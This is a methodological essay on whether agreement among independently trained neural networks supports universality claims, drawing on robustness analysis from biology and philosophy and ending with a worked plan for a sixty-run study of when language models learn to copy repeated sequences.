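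When records are missing, researchers can try to infer a family tree from the models' behavior, much as biologists infer one from DNA. They give all the models the same prompts, calculate how much each pair's outputs differ, and group the closest models first. This requires no access to weights or training data, so the tree can include closed models. The method works best when a few models with known ancestry are available to check the tree.

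Using a family tree based on models' behavior to test a universality claim can be circular, though. If two unrelated models converged on the same behavior, the method may place them in one family, and the researcher would then discount evidence that supports the claim. The method can also miss true relatives, since heavy fine-tuning can greatly change a copy's outputs. Meaningless details are better evidence of descent than useful behavior. Two models might learn that Paris is in France from separate books, but they are unlikely to continue a random string in the same odd way unless they share weights, a teacher or some text.

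### Removing the similarity of the inputs

The test inputs are another common cause of similarity, as the high scores of untrained networks showed. To adjust for this, a researcher can make a table of similarities between the raw inputs, alongside one for each network, and calculate a partial correlation:

(r_AB − r_AX r_BX) / √((1 − r_AX²)(1 − r_BX²))

Here r_AB is the correlation between the tables of networks A and B, and r_AX and r_BX are their correlations with the table of inputs. If r_AB is 0.6 and the other two are both 0.7, the adjusted correlation is 0.11/0.51, or about 0.22. The inputs would then explain most of the apparent agreement.

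The result depends on how the researcher measures input similarity. Comparing pixels would miss that two images have the same unusual texture in different places. The adjustment can also remove too much. Photographs of dogs have somewhat similar pixels, so if a network learns to represent dogs similarly, the adjustment will attribute some of that learning to the inputs.

Groups of similar test images can also make models look more alike. On 2,500 chest X-rays, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues measured how much the models' sets of ten nearest neighbors overlapped. The average overlap was 0.334 on children's X-rays and only 0.071 on those from one large hospital in Boston. If every model grouped the sample's 38 children's X-rays together but arranged them at random within the group, each image's ten nearest neighbors would come from the other 37, and the expected overlap would be 10/37, or 0.27.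 Much of the apparent agreement could therefore come from detecting that the patient is a child or that the image comes from a particular source. Comparing images only within one source would show whether the models share any finer distinctions.

### What "independently trained" means

Papers on convergence often describe their models as independently trained. Shang and colleagues use the term for models that have distinct architectures, objectives, optimization procedures and methods of selecting data, but not necessarily different data. They note that most of their language models draw on the same kinds of source, such as the Common Crawl archive of web pages, GitHub, books and Wikipedia, and that complete independence is unattainable at this scale.

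This definition is fair, but some of the pairs do not fully meet it. The 25 vision models come from six pretraining methods, several of them used at more than one model size, and the 19 language models come from five families. Two sizes of one family usually have nearly the same architecture, objective and data, so the 946 pairs come from something closer to 11 groups than 44 independent models.

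They give three reasons to think that shared data are not the whole explanation. The most persuasive is that vision and language models agree somewhat, with an average similarity of 0.31, even though one learns from images and the other from text. Training on captions does not seem to explain this agreement, because DINO, which learns from images alone, scored 0.306 with a Llama model, compared with 0.311 for the caption-trained CLIP.

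Models trained on very different image collections still agree. A large CLIP model trained on web images and a smaller model trained on ImageNet scored 0.376. This is below the average of 0.45 for vision models, but the two models also differ in size and objective, so the gap can't be attributed to data. The researchers also report that the choice of dataset had little effect among vision models with the same objective.

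Their last reason is that untrained networks scored near zero. This rules out architecture alone as the cause, but it does not show whether data is the cause, because untrained networks have not seen any data.

Some of Shang and colleagues' results are also consistent with an effect of shared data. Language models, which have many data sources in common, had the highest average similarity, at 0.73. However, they are also all trained to predict text, which could also make them more similar. Shang and colleagues conclude that how to separate the effect of shared training data from that of the shared structure of the world remains an open question.

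Choosing models from different companies does not solve the problem either. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compares four small models, chosen partly to separate the effects of architecture and data. Qwen2, Phi-3 and Mistral are decoders, which read text from left to right, while the part of FLAN-T5 that he tested is an encoder, which reads in both directions. In the middle layers, the three decoders had CKA scores of 0.16 to 0.42 with one another and at most 0.11 with FLAN-T5. Cárdenas Piepereit took this as a sign that architecture predicts similarity better than the developer or the source of the data does.

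The design cannot support that comparison. Each model comes from a different company, so the effect of sharing a developer can't be estimated. FLAN-T5 is the only encoder, and it also differs from the others in its data and objective. The choice of measure also matters, since mKNN did not separate pairs of decoders from pairs of a decoder and FLAN-T5. It ranged from 0.19 to 0.43 for the first group and from 0.10 to 0.40 for the second.

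In another of his tests, most of the models represented related words, such as those that often appear in the same texts, as similar more reliably than they did synonyms. He considers this more consistent with shared word statistics than with a deeper convergence on meaning. But the test used only 12 pairs of each kind, and he acknowledges that his data are not enough to decide between the explanations.

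### Shared data as a confound or an explanation

A confound is an outside factor that could produce a result on its own and so mislead someone about the result's cause. Whether shared data are a confound depends on the claim.

| Claim | Role of shared data | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Networks trained on this collection of web text learn B | Part of the claim | Several architectures and recipes trained on the collection |
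| Transformers and state-space models learn B whatever their data | Confound | Both architectures trained on several unrelated collections |
| Networks learn B because the world is structured that way | Confound | Networks trained on sources with separate origins |

There is a good case for treating shared data as an explanation of why networks agree. If the researcher removed every common influence, there would be no reason to expect agreement. Physicists accept shared dimension and symmetry as an explanation of why two magnets have the same critical exponents. Similarly, finding that web text leads many architectures to one representation would be a discovery about web text and about learning, and it would be useful to anyone who works with models trained on such text.

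The opposing argument is that a dataset is a sample of the world with its own duplicates, fashions and mistakes. If 20 networks learn the same false date from copies of one web page, their agreement is no better evidence for the date than the page itself. Networks could also share a representation because of quirks in their shared data. Someone who expects that representation in a network trained on hospital records or robot sensors would be relying on evidence that comes entirely from the web.

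Each argument is right about a different claim. In the four-slot sentence from the first section, the data belong to the conditions C. If researchers name the dataset there, shared data are no longer a confound, but the claim covers only networks trained on that dataset. Problems arise when researchers hold the data nearly constant and then leave them out of the conclusion.

The claim about the world is the hardest to test. Training networks on sources that different people produced by different methods would test it better than splitting one collection in half, because both halves have the same origin. For example, one network could learn about cities from surveyors' distance measurements, and another from navigators' compass bearings. If both networks developed the same map, shared documents could not be the reason.

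Errors in the two maps would also be informative. The networks can learn correct positions from either source, but if both maps put the same city 50 kilometers too far north, the surveyors and navigators may have copied from the same atlas.

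## What agreement among different networks supports

Some agreement among networks may remain after a researcher has accounted for shared data, weights and recipes. Since the 1960s, biologists and philosophers have debated what such agreement supports, under the name robustness analysis. Robustness analysis is the search for results that hold across several different models, and for the common structure that produces them. The models in that debate were mostly sets of equations that people used to learn about something else, such as an animal population or an economy.

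### Truth from several false models

Levins (1966) argued in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* that a faithful model of several interacting species might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, and that nobody could solve the equations or make sense of the answer. Biologists therefore simplify, but then they can't be sure whether a result comes from the biology in the model or from the simplifications. Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies," and he called a conclusion a robust theorem if the different models gave similar results.

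His example is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, meaning that they can live in a wide range of conditions. One of his three models gives a species a fixed amount of fitness to divide among conditions. For a simple version, suppose that 60% of years are wet and the rest are dry, and that the species' fitness values in the two, W₁ and W₂, must add up to 1. Growth multiplies from year to year, so in the long run it depends on

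W₁^0.6 · W₂^0.4

This is largest at W₁ = 0.6 and W₂ = 0.4, so the best strategy is to cope with both. A species with W₂ = 0 would die out in the first dry year. If the variation is in space instead, and each animal spends 60% of its time in wet places, its fitness is the average 0.6W₁ + 0.4W₂. This is largest at W₁ = 1, so specializing is better.

A second model has two distinct habitats and a set of body types, each suited to particular conditions. These two models only identify the best possible population, so Levins added a third with a simple genetic system to check where natural selection would lead. All three models link uncertainty to broader niches.

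He also described a result that is not robust, that populations with a high growth rate r are smaller on average. It follows from the logistic equation,

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

where x is the size of the population and K, the number that the environment can support, varies. It also follows from a quite different model of many predators and prey that has no K. Levins traced this agreement to a property that both models have by accident. In each, a high r speeds up growth when the population is small but also speeds up the crash when it is too large, which nobody had intended r to mean. Subtracting a term px for additional predation can reverse the result. With K fixed, the population then settles at K(1 − p/r), so for K = 1,000 and p = 0.1 it settles at 500 if r = 0.2 and at 800 if r = 0.5.

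### The objection from false models

The philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea to experiments and measurements in 1981. *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (Schupbach, 2018) recounts his argument. If n methods each fail independently with probability p, they all fail with probability pⁿ. Three independent methods that each fail 20% of the time would all fail only 0.8% of the time. But if a common cause makes every method fail in 5% of cases, they will all fail at least 5% of the time, however many methods a researcher adds. Wimsatt warned that people who wrongly presume independence will see "illusory robustness".

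Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, doubted that agreement among models is evidence about the world. Suppose every model in a set implies a result R. If we know one of the models is true, R must be true. If we know they are all false, or don't know whether any of them is true, their agreement does not establish R.

*Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) uses Thomas Schelling's model of segregation to illustrate the problem. Members of two groups move around a checkerboard, and the groups end up in separate neighborhoods even if people want only a third of their neighbors to be like them. In an extended version, people consider everyone within a certain distance. Showing that a result holds for every distance establishes it for a real city only if one of these versions is the correct model of that city. If people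 there choose their homes mainly by price, all the versions may be wrong.

Requiring independent models does not solve this, because competing models of one city are not independent. If one is true, the others are false. They also share assumptions by design, so finding a result in one makes it more likely in the next. Agreement among the models may therefore reflect, in Orzack and Sober's words, "something common among the frameworks" and nothing about the world.

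Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, objected to dividing models into true and false ones, since most useful models are partly true. Let C be the core that all the models share, and let V₁, V₂ and so on be the parts that differ. Working through the models shows that

C and V₁ together imply R

C and V₂ together imply R

and so on. C therefore implies R whenever at least one of the V's holds. If the V's cover every possibility, C implies R by itself. If they cover only a wide range, a biologist can still claim that C usually implies R, which Levins thought "may be good biology" even if it would not excite a mathematician. Observation enters when biologists choose the core and the plausible V's, and again when they test the predictions.

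This is a good reply, but it changes the conclusion. Agreement among the models supports "if C, then R", and concluding R also requires evidence for C. Houkes and colleagues describe a later defense, developed for economic models, that accepts this requirement. On that view, agreement can increase confidence in a result by showing that it does not depend on particular doubtful assumptions, if the main shared assumptions are reasonably realistic.

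### Finding the common structure

The philosopher Michael Weisberg made the conditional the goal of the method. His 2006 version has four steps:

1. Examine a varied group of models and find a result that they share.
2. Find the structure that the models have in common and that produces the result.
3. State a conditional, with an interpretation of what the structure stands for in the world: other things being equal, if this structure is present, the result will occur.
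4. Change the models further to find out where the conditional stops holding.

The standard example is the Volterra principle, which concerns a poison that kills both predators and prey. In the simplest model, V prey and P predators change according to

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = bVP − mP

The prey population V and the predator population P balance at V = m/b and P = r/a. With r = 0.5, a = 0.01, b = 0.001 and m = 0.3, there are 300 prey and 50 predators. A poison that adds 0.1 to the death rate of both species lowers r to 0.4 and raises m to 0.4, so the balance moves to 400 prey and 40 predators. The poison increases the number of prey because it also kills the animals that eat them.

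The common structure is negative coupling, in which more prey lead to more predators and more predators lead to fewer prey. If two species are coupled this way, a general poison will increase the prey and reduce the predators, other things being equal.

The same steps work for networks. For McCracken and colleagues' results on modular addition, the conditional might be that if a network has learned encodings, it uses a logarithmic number of frequencies. The MLP without learned encodings used every available frequency, so the pattern does not hold for all networks. This contrast does not prove that the encodings are responsible, since the networks may differ in other ways. Adding learned encodings to that MLP and changing nothing else would be a better test of step 2.

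A researcher can also produce agreement by choosing which models to keep. Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman reported in 2008 that the Volterra principle also holds in simulations of individual animals. Houkes and Vaesen have argued that if a simulation had not shown the principle, researchers would have replaced it with a more sophisticated one that did. Selecting models this way can be a sensible way to calibrate a new technique, but the resulting agreement is not evidence for the principle. A researcher who adjusts an architecture until it develops the expected circuit likewise cannot count that architecture as another independent success.

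### Parameters, structure and representation

Weisberg and Reisman distinguished three kinds of robustness by what the researcher changes. The table's modeling examples come from Houkes and colleagues and from Schupbach.

| Kind | What changes | Example from modeling | Counterpart in networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter | Numerical settings | The size of Schelling's checkerboard | Width, learning rate or seed |
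| Structural | Individual assumptions | Whether the rate at which predators catch prey is proportional to their number | Learned or constant attention; residual connections or none |
| Representational | The whole framework | Simulated animals instead of equations for populations | State-space models instead of transformers |

The counterparts are only approximate. A seed is not really a setting that someone would tune, and replacing a transformer with a state-space model leaves a lot unchanged, because both networks usually learn by gradient descent, often from the same text and with the same objective. A change as large as the one from equations to simulated animals might require a learner that is not a neural network, such as a set of decision trees.

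Houkes and colleagues note that representational changes seem the most valuable, because the models share the least, but successful examples are hard to find. Failures can be at least as useful. One team modeled communities of scientists as people exchanging arguments and could not reproduce the findings of earlier models, which helped the team identify the assumptions behind those findings. When Qiu and colleagues trained MLPs without adjusting the learning rate for width, the loss curves separated, and this failure was informative in the same way.

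In machine learning, "robust" usually describes one model whose performance holds up when its inputs or conditions of use change, as with the robust image classifiers discussed earlier. Using the word in either sense requires saying what stays stable, what changes, how far it changes, and how much the stable property may vary. In a universality claim, these details should go in the four slots of behavior, population, conditions and tolerance.

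### Networks as targets and as models

Levins used equations to learn about animals, and agreement among three sets of equations includes no observations of animals. Most research on universality, though, studies trained networks themselves, so finding a circuit in 30 transformers provides 30 observations of the kind of system being studied.

Such a study infers from a sample of networks to a population, and the inference can fail for the reasons given earlier, such as biased selection and shared lineage. Orzack and Sober's objection does not apply, because a network is not a true or false description of the population it belongs to, so agreement among networks is more like agreement among experiments. Michael Bycroft draws on experimental science to defend a fallible form of robustness analysis that includes empirical data, although he expects it to have limited use for models.

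Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, contrasts agreement among experiments with agreement among models. When several experiments detect the same motion, a hypothesis about its cause can explain all the detections. When several models predict that a measure will end an epidemic, the hypothesis that the measure will work does not alone explain their predictions. The explanation must also include the hypothesis that the models are adequate, and not just by luck, for determining whether the measure works. Harris compares this to a bathroom scale, whose reading depends on both a person's weight and whether the scale works. She argues that the hypothesis about the models' adequacy is unavailable when they make incompatible assumptions about the system they represent.

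Levins's original problem applies again when researchers use networks as models of something else. For example, using small networks to learn about a frontier model requires a reason to expect the behavior at the larger size. Small networks still have an advantage over Levins's equations because they belong to the same broad class as their target. Researchers can follow a trend across sizes and check whether it holds at the largest size they can test.

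Agreement among networks gives weaker support for claims about brains. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained recurrent networks with different architectures on tasks from neuroscience, and the networks often developed similar dynamics. This suggests that a recurrent network that learns such a task by adjusting its weights to reduce its errors will tend to develop these dynamics. A brain also has recurrent connections, but it may learn by a different rule, and it has to do much more than one task. Researchers could test whether the dynamics appear in brains by recording brain activity, but not by training more networks with the same method.

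One study can support claims about networks themselves and about what they model. The 2,880 networks per task are direct evidence about recurrent networks trained in the ways the researchers chose, and they are also models of a brain. The theories that derive scaling exponents are models in Levins's sense too, but they model networks.

### Ruling out rival explanations

Even when the networks themselves are the object of study, a researcher may want to explain their agreement as well as describe it. Schupbach argues that further cases support an explanation when they rule out its rivals, even if the cases are not independent. His main example began in 1827, when the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen particles moving in water. Particles from other plants and powdered minerals moved too. Later experimenters changed the container, the liquid and the lighting, but the motion continued. Einstein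 explained the motion in 1905 by the movement of molecules in the liquid, and the physicist Jean Perrin treated its persistence across these changes as evidence for that explanation.

These experiments were not independent. An experiment with water and one with alcohol might be the same in almost every other way, so seeing the motion in one made it more likely in the other, and both could mislead for the same reason. But some people had suspected that the motion came from a sexual drive in pollen. Mineral dust has no such drive, so one experiment with minerals gave stronger evidence against that idea than another hundred with pollen would have.

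Harris restates the five conditions of Schupbach's account. Suppose researchers want to know why transformers develop attention heads that attend to the preceding token. One explanation is that these heads help predict text, and a rival is that the Adam optimizer tends to produce them.

1. **Past detections.** Researchers have found the heads in several networks, all of which learned with Adam.
2. **Success.** Either explanation would account for these findings.
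3. **Competition.** The two explanations can't both be true, or one leaves nothing for the other to explain.
4. **Discrimination.** In a network that learns equally well with a different kind of optimizer, the first explanation strongly predicts the heads and the rival strongly predicts their absence.
5. **New detection.** A researcher trains such a network and finds the heads.

We should then be more confident in the first explanation. Another network trained with Adam would fail the fourth condition, because both explanations predict the same result for it.

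Few explanations of network behavior make predictions as definite as the fourth condition requires. A likelihood ratio handles weaker ones. It divides the probability of the evidence under the hypothesis by its probability under the rival. Suppose that each agreement has a probability of 0.9 under the hypothesis and 0.3 under the rival. Three independent agreements then favor the hypothesis by

0.9³ / 0.3³ = 0.729 / 0.027 = 27 to 1

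After three agreements, someone who at first thought the rival explanation 20 times as likely would have odds of 27 to 20 for the hypothesis, or a probability of 57% if these are the only two explanations. One network without the behavior favors the rival by 0.7/0.1, or 7 to 1. Three agreements and one failure together favor the hypothesis by 27/7, or only about 4 to 1.

The ratio is smaller if the rival is a shared recipe that could affect all three networks at once.

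| What the rival implies | Probability of three agreements under the hypothesis | Under the rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each network has a separate 30% chance of agreeing | 0.729 | 0.027 | 27 |
| There is a 30% chance that the recipe makes all three agree | 0.729 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| The recipe makes agreement as likely as the hypothesis does | 0.729 | 0.729 | 1 |

In the bottom row, the agreement does not favor the hypothesis over this rival at all, and training 300 more networks with the same recipe would not change that. Those extra networks could still be evidence against another rival, such as the possibility that the first three networks agreed by luck.

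The choice of what to vary next therefore depends on which rivals remain. Suppose that a behavior has three possible explanations, each with an initial probability of one third: the task requires it, the optimizer produces it, or a peculiarity of the dataset produces it. Changing the optimizer lowers the probability of agreement from 0.9 to 0.3 if the optimizer is responsible, and changing the dataset has the same effect if the dataset is responsible. Every network in this table shows the behavior:

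| Networks tested | Task | Optimizer | Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with a new optimizer | 43% | 14% | 43% |
| Two, each with a different new optimizer | 47% | 5% | 47% |
| One with a new optimizer and one with new data | 60% | 20% | 20% |

Trying more optimizers can't raise the probability of the task explanation above 50%, because the dataset explanation predicts the same results. Shang and colleagues' comparison of a language model with DINO, which learned without captions, was more useful because it tested a specific rival explanation.

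### Limits of varied evidence

Schupbach's account works best when researchers know the serious rivals. Suppose that someone gives the hypothesis a 45% chance, a known rival 45%, and explanations that nobody has thought of 10%. Even if further experiments nearly rule out the known rival, the probability of the hypothesis will not rise above 0.45/0.55, or about 82%, as long as the unknown explanations predict the results equally well. The 10% is a guess, but leaving it out means assuming 0%, which is less cautious.

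*Derivational Robustness and Independence* makes the related point that showing a model's result does not depend on one doubtful assumption leaves every other shared assumption in place, and one of those may be false and responsible for the result. For networks, changing the optimizer does not test the effect of a shared dataset, and changing the optimizer and dataset does not test the effect of a shared objective.

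In 2011, Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova went further, arguing that models are rarely independent in the way robustness analysis requires, and that the method can help discover hypotheses but not justify them. This is a serious objection to using small networks as models of large ones or of brains. It is weaker when the networks themselves are the subject of study, because each new network provides data. Even then, agreement alone does not identify a mechanism, so a causal claim still requires interventions such as ablation.

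Varied evidence is not always stronger than repeated evidence, either. Suppose a researcher uses an automated tool to look for a circuit in one network. If the tool works, it is always right. If it is faulty, it reports the circuit 20% of the time, whether or not the circuit is there. The researcher can run one tool on two sets of prompts or two separate tools once each. The table shows how strongly two positive reports favor the presence of the circuit in each case.

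| Chance that a tool works | One tool twice, random faults | Two tools | One tool twice, repeated faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 50% | 26 to 1 | 36 to 1 | 6 to 1 |

With an unpromising tool, repeating the test can be better than using a second tool. A tool with random faults would report the circuit twice in a row only 4% of the time, so two positive reports are also evidence that the tool works. This advantage disappears in the last column, where a faulty tool gives the same answer both times. Many faults in measuring networks repeat in this way. For example, an inflated CKA score will be inflated again if a researcher repeats the comparison with networks of the same width and the same number of inputs. A different measure is therefore usually the better check.

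## Planning a study with sixty training runs

Suppose a researcher can train sixty language models and wants to test the claim that small language models learn to continue a repeated sequence after the same number of training tokens, whatever their architecture. This study is hypothetical, and its numbers are illustrative unless a source is named. The scale is realistic. In *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, Cacioli (2026) trained 45 models with 2.9 to 33.5 million weights in 31.4 hours on one graphics card, although the sixty-run study would need more text per model.

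### Filling the four slots

| Slot | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| P: population | 80 designs: transformers, Mamba, RWKV and hybrids that alternate attention and Mamba layers, each with one of five depths (4 to 12 layers) and one of four widths |
| C: conditions | 1 billion tokens of web text; AdamW; batches of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens; learning rate tuned for each design |
| B: behavior | Onset: the number of training tokens after which the model first continues a repeated random sequence with 50% accuracy |
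| T: tolerance | Within 0.06 of the median design's onset on a log₁₀ scale, or from 13% fewer tokens to 15% more |

The measure of behavior has to work on models without attention heads. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, showed models a random sequence twice and measured how strongly each head attended to the token it should copy. They also counted how often the model's top prediction was correct. This second measure works for any language model, so the researcher uses it on 1,000 sequences of 20 tokens. The researcher excludes the first token of the second copy because nothing before it indicates that a repetition is about to start.

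The study uses short sequences because with long ones it would partly measure memory capacity. Mamba and RWKV store what they have read in a fixed-size state, and *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi et al., 2024) proved that such a state limits how much a model can copy.

Loss on the second copy would be a misleading measure here. A model that guesses evenly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8. If it learns that recent tokens tend to recur, but not in what order, it can guess evenly among the 20 it has just read. This would lower its loss to ln 20, or about 3.0, but its accuracy would still be only about 5%.

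A threshold can also turn evaluation noise into apparent differences between runs. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) trained sixty agents in a small grid world and recorded whether each had acquired its task by passing a threshold. Evaluation noise accounted for 76% of the variation in this result among the 30 recurrent agents, and replaying their saved checkpoints with new random numbers changed the result for 8 of them. Each of those evaluations used only 32 episodes, so using 1,000 sequences should reduce the problem. The researcher can check this by rescoring checkpoints near the onset with new sequences.

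The batch and context sizes have to stay fixed because they affect the onset. Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads appear in transformers after about

N = 574,000 · b^0.63 · c^0.38

training tokens, where b is the number of sequences in a batch and c is the number of tokens in each. For this plan, the formula gives 170 million tokens. Testing the models every 10 updates, or 1.3 million tokens, locates an onset there to within 1%.

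The learning rate, by contrast, should vary between designs. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) reports that such models succeed at recall and copying only in a very narrow range of learning rates. *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) found that state-space models tolerated a surprisingly wide range of learning rates on a recall task, but that other designs made up largely of state-space layers worked only in a narrow range. The researcher therefore tunes the learning rate for each design by its loss on ordinary text, using extra runs that do not count toward the sixty.

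The population leaves out two older state-space designs, H3 and Hyena. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) found that both fail at associative recall, in which a model retrieves the item paired with a cue. Including them would probably refute the claim. Excluding them in advance is legitimate, but the wording of the claim then has to change from "whatever their architecture" to "in these four families".

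The tolerance is about 15% because, if onsets differ by no more than that, someone who knows the onset for one design can decide when to save checkpoints of another.

### More architectures or more seeds

Let A be the variance of the onset among architectures and S the variance among seeds of one architecture. With a architectures and s seeds of each, the average onset has variance

A/a + S/(a × s)

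Suppose that the standard deviations are 0.02 and 0.01 on the log scale, or about 5% and 2% of the onset. Then A = 0.0004 and S = 0.0001. Six architectures with 10 seeds each give a standard error of

√(0.0004/6 + 0.0001/60) ≈ 0.0083

and 20 architectures with three seeds each give

√(0.0004/20 + 0.0001/60) ≈ 0.0047

The second term is the same in both because both designs use sixty runs, so the whole improvement comes from the first.

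| Architectures × seeds | Standard error of the average | Upper limit on the true spread | Upper limit on the share of exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 30 | 0.0142 | 0.32 | 78% |
| 6 × 10 | 0.0083 | 0.042 | 39% |
| 20 × 3 | 0.0047 | 0.027 | 14% |
| 30 × 2 | 0.0039 | 0.026 | 9.5% |
| 60 × 1 | 0.0029 | 0.024 | 4.9% |

The third column gives the largest true standard deviation of the architectures' averages that is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a measured standard deviation of 0.020, if the averages follow a normal distribution. The last column uses the calculation from the section on populations, for the case where every architecture tested agrees.

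Reveron-Fonseca's study of sixty agents used the first of these designs, with 30 seeds of a recurrent network and 30 of a network without memory. This design suits a claim about those two networks but provides very little evidence about architectures in general.

With one seed per architecture, which the table seems to favor, the researcher can't separate A from S, because the variance among the sixty results is A + S. A late run could be due to the architecture or the seed. With s seeds per architecture, the researcher can estimate S from the variation within architectures, then subtract S/s from the variance of the architectures' averages to estimate A. Two seeds are enough in principle, but a third helps show which of two conflicting runs is unusual.

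Architectures agree only if the spread between them is small. A small standard error on their average does not show this. Suppose that half of them reach the threshold at 100 million tokens and half at 300 million. With enough architectures in each half, the standard error of the average on the log scale would be very small. But that average corresponds to 173 million tokens, and no architecture reaches the threshold anywhere near that point.

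Estimating a spread takes many units. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated how reliably its tests distinguish AI models, on a scale where 0 means the differences are all noise. With only five models, the estimate was 0.251 and its 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.879.

The formula also assumes that every run has its own seed. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) used the same six seeds for each of its three architectures, so for each seed, all three were trained on the same text in the same order. This pairing makes comparisons between architectures more precise but the overall average less precise, because adding architectures no longer averages out the effects of data order.

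In a real study, you would estimate A and S from a pilot, and a small pilot gives imprecise estimates. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, used two runs of each of two training methods to calculate how many runs would be needed to show that the methods perform equally well. They got 12 per method, but the variance estimate was so uncertain that the number could have been anywhere from 4 to 3,542. They suggest using an upper confidence bound on the pilot's variance instead of the estimate itself.

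### Spending the sixty runs

The researcher does not spend all sixty runs on the main sample:

| Part of the study | Networks | Conditions | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sample | 12 designs, three drawn at random from each family | Web text, AdamW | 12 × 3 seeds = 36 |
| Crossed part | 6 of the 12 | Web text with Muon; code with AdamW; code with Muon | 6 × 3 combinations = 18 |
| Positive control | One transformer from the sample | Batches of 160 sequences instead of 128 | 3 |
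| Expected failure | One-layer transformer | Web text, AdamW | 3 |

Unlike AdamW, the Muon optimizer adjusts whole weight matrices together. Code is a useful second dataset because its patterns of repetition differ from those in prose. Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads did not form when only 30% of training passages contained a repeated pair of tokens.

The crossed part uses 18 runs, enough to add six designs to the main sample. If every design agreed, a sample of 18 designs would put an upper limit of 15% on the share of exceptions, compared with 22% for 12 designs. The crossed part can't separate interactions from seed noise because it has only one run per design in each combination, and it doesn't test the other six designs with the new data or optimizer. Crossing all 12 designs with three seeds in every combination would solve both problems, but it would take 144 runs.

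The positive control tests whether the study could detect a difference as large as the tolerance. According to the formula from Aoyama and colleagues, increasing the batch from 128 to 160 sequences should delay the onset by 0.63 × log₁₀(1.25), or 0.061. With three runs at each batch size, the difference has a standard error of about 0.008, so a delay of 0.061 should be obvious. If it does not appear, either the measure is too crude or the formula does not hold here, and agreement among architectures would be hard to interpret.

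The one-layer transformer tests for the opposite error, which is counting a network as successful when it has failed. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that one layer cannot do the task unless it is exponentially larger than a two-layer network that can. This control must have no convolution, because *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* found that adding one lets a single-layer transformer solve a recall task. In the same paper, the loss of a one-layer transformer dropped as if an induction head were forming, although the network never solved the task, which is another reason to use accuracy rather than loss.

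### Rules written before the results

The researcher writes down these rules before training the sixty networks:

1. The study can support agreement only if the larger batch delays the onset, with a 90% interval entirely above zero, and no one-layer transformer reaches 50% accuracy.
2. A design agrees if the 90% interval for its distance from the median of the 12 lies entirely within ±0.06. It deviates if the interval lies entirely outside that range. Otherwise it is undecided.
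3. A design also deviates if any of its runs fails to reach 50% accuracy within 1 billion tokens.
4. "Most designs agree" requires at least 10 of the 12 to agree. Undecided designs do not count toward the 10.
5. The claim extends to another combination of data and optimizer only if all six runs there are within 0.06 of that combination's median.

Rule 2 is an equivalence test. Knopov and Shvai do not rely on their run-count formula below five runs per method, partly because two or three runs give a poor estimate of the spread between runs. The researcher can use three runs per design by pooling the seed variance over all 12 designs, which assumes that the variance is similar in each. The interval then extends about 0.010 on either side, so a design agrees if its average is within 0.050 of the median. Even if the standard deviation among architectures is 0.02, there is roughly a 15% chance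 that at least one of the 12 will fall outside this limit.

The number in rule 4 comes from the upper bound on exceptions. With 10 of 12 designs agreeing, up to 44% of the population could be exceptions, so "most" is justified. With nine agreeing, the bound rises to 53%, which is too high to claim "most".

Shi and colleagues used a simpler rule in their training experiments. They trained separate pairs of runs, counted the pairs that differed by no more than a preset tolerance, and calculated a one-sided 95% bound on the proportion that agree. The 12 designs here would form six pairs, and if all six agreed, the researcher could conclude that at least 61% of such pairs agree. This method needs no estimate of seed variance, but it reduces 12 designs to six observations.

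Preregistration means recording a dated plan before seeing the results. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes that machine learning researchers fill in one form before training and a second, with a field for changes of plan, before the final test. In this study, the second form would come after the learning-rate search. When Hofman and colleagues tried the forms with six doctoral students, half said they would respond to a disappointing result in ways that reused the test data.

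A plan should also specify how to handle a near miss. Cacioli registered the prediction that more than half of the test cases in each of nine groups of models would show a steadily increasing effect. Eight groups met the criterion, but in the ninth only 12 of 25 cases showed the effect. Cacioli called the hypothesis "partially confirmed", although the registered criterion required all nine groups to pass. Shi and colleagues' rule for a near miss was to report both that the result missed the threshold and how large the trend was.

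The study also needs a rule for departures from the plan. *IatroBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, includes a table comparing each registered test with the test as run. The plan for *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) was stricter, specifying that any recorded deviation would make every claim "descriptive only". That may be too severe for a small change, but it removes the temptation to decide afterward which changes matter.

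### Three outcomes and their wording

In each of these outcomes, both controls behave as expected and the median onset on web text with AdamW is 170 million tokens.

**The spread is small everywhere.** All 12 designs agree, and their averages have a standard deviation of 0.021. Subtracting the seed variance leaves about 0.020 among architectures, with an upper limit of about 0.03. All 18 runs in the crossed part are within tolerance. The strongest claim is:

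> With 95% confidence, at least 78% of the 80 designs learn to continue a repeated 20-token sequence after roughly the same number of training tokens, to within about 15%, when trained on this web text with AdamW and these batch and context sizes. Six designs also agreed, in single runs, on code and with Muon.

The researcher can't replace "at least 78%" with "all", because 68 of the designs remain untested. The researcher also can't claim that the onset always occurs at 170 million, because changing the batch size in the positive control moved it.

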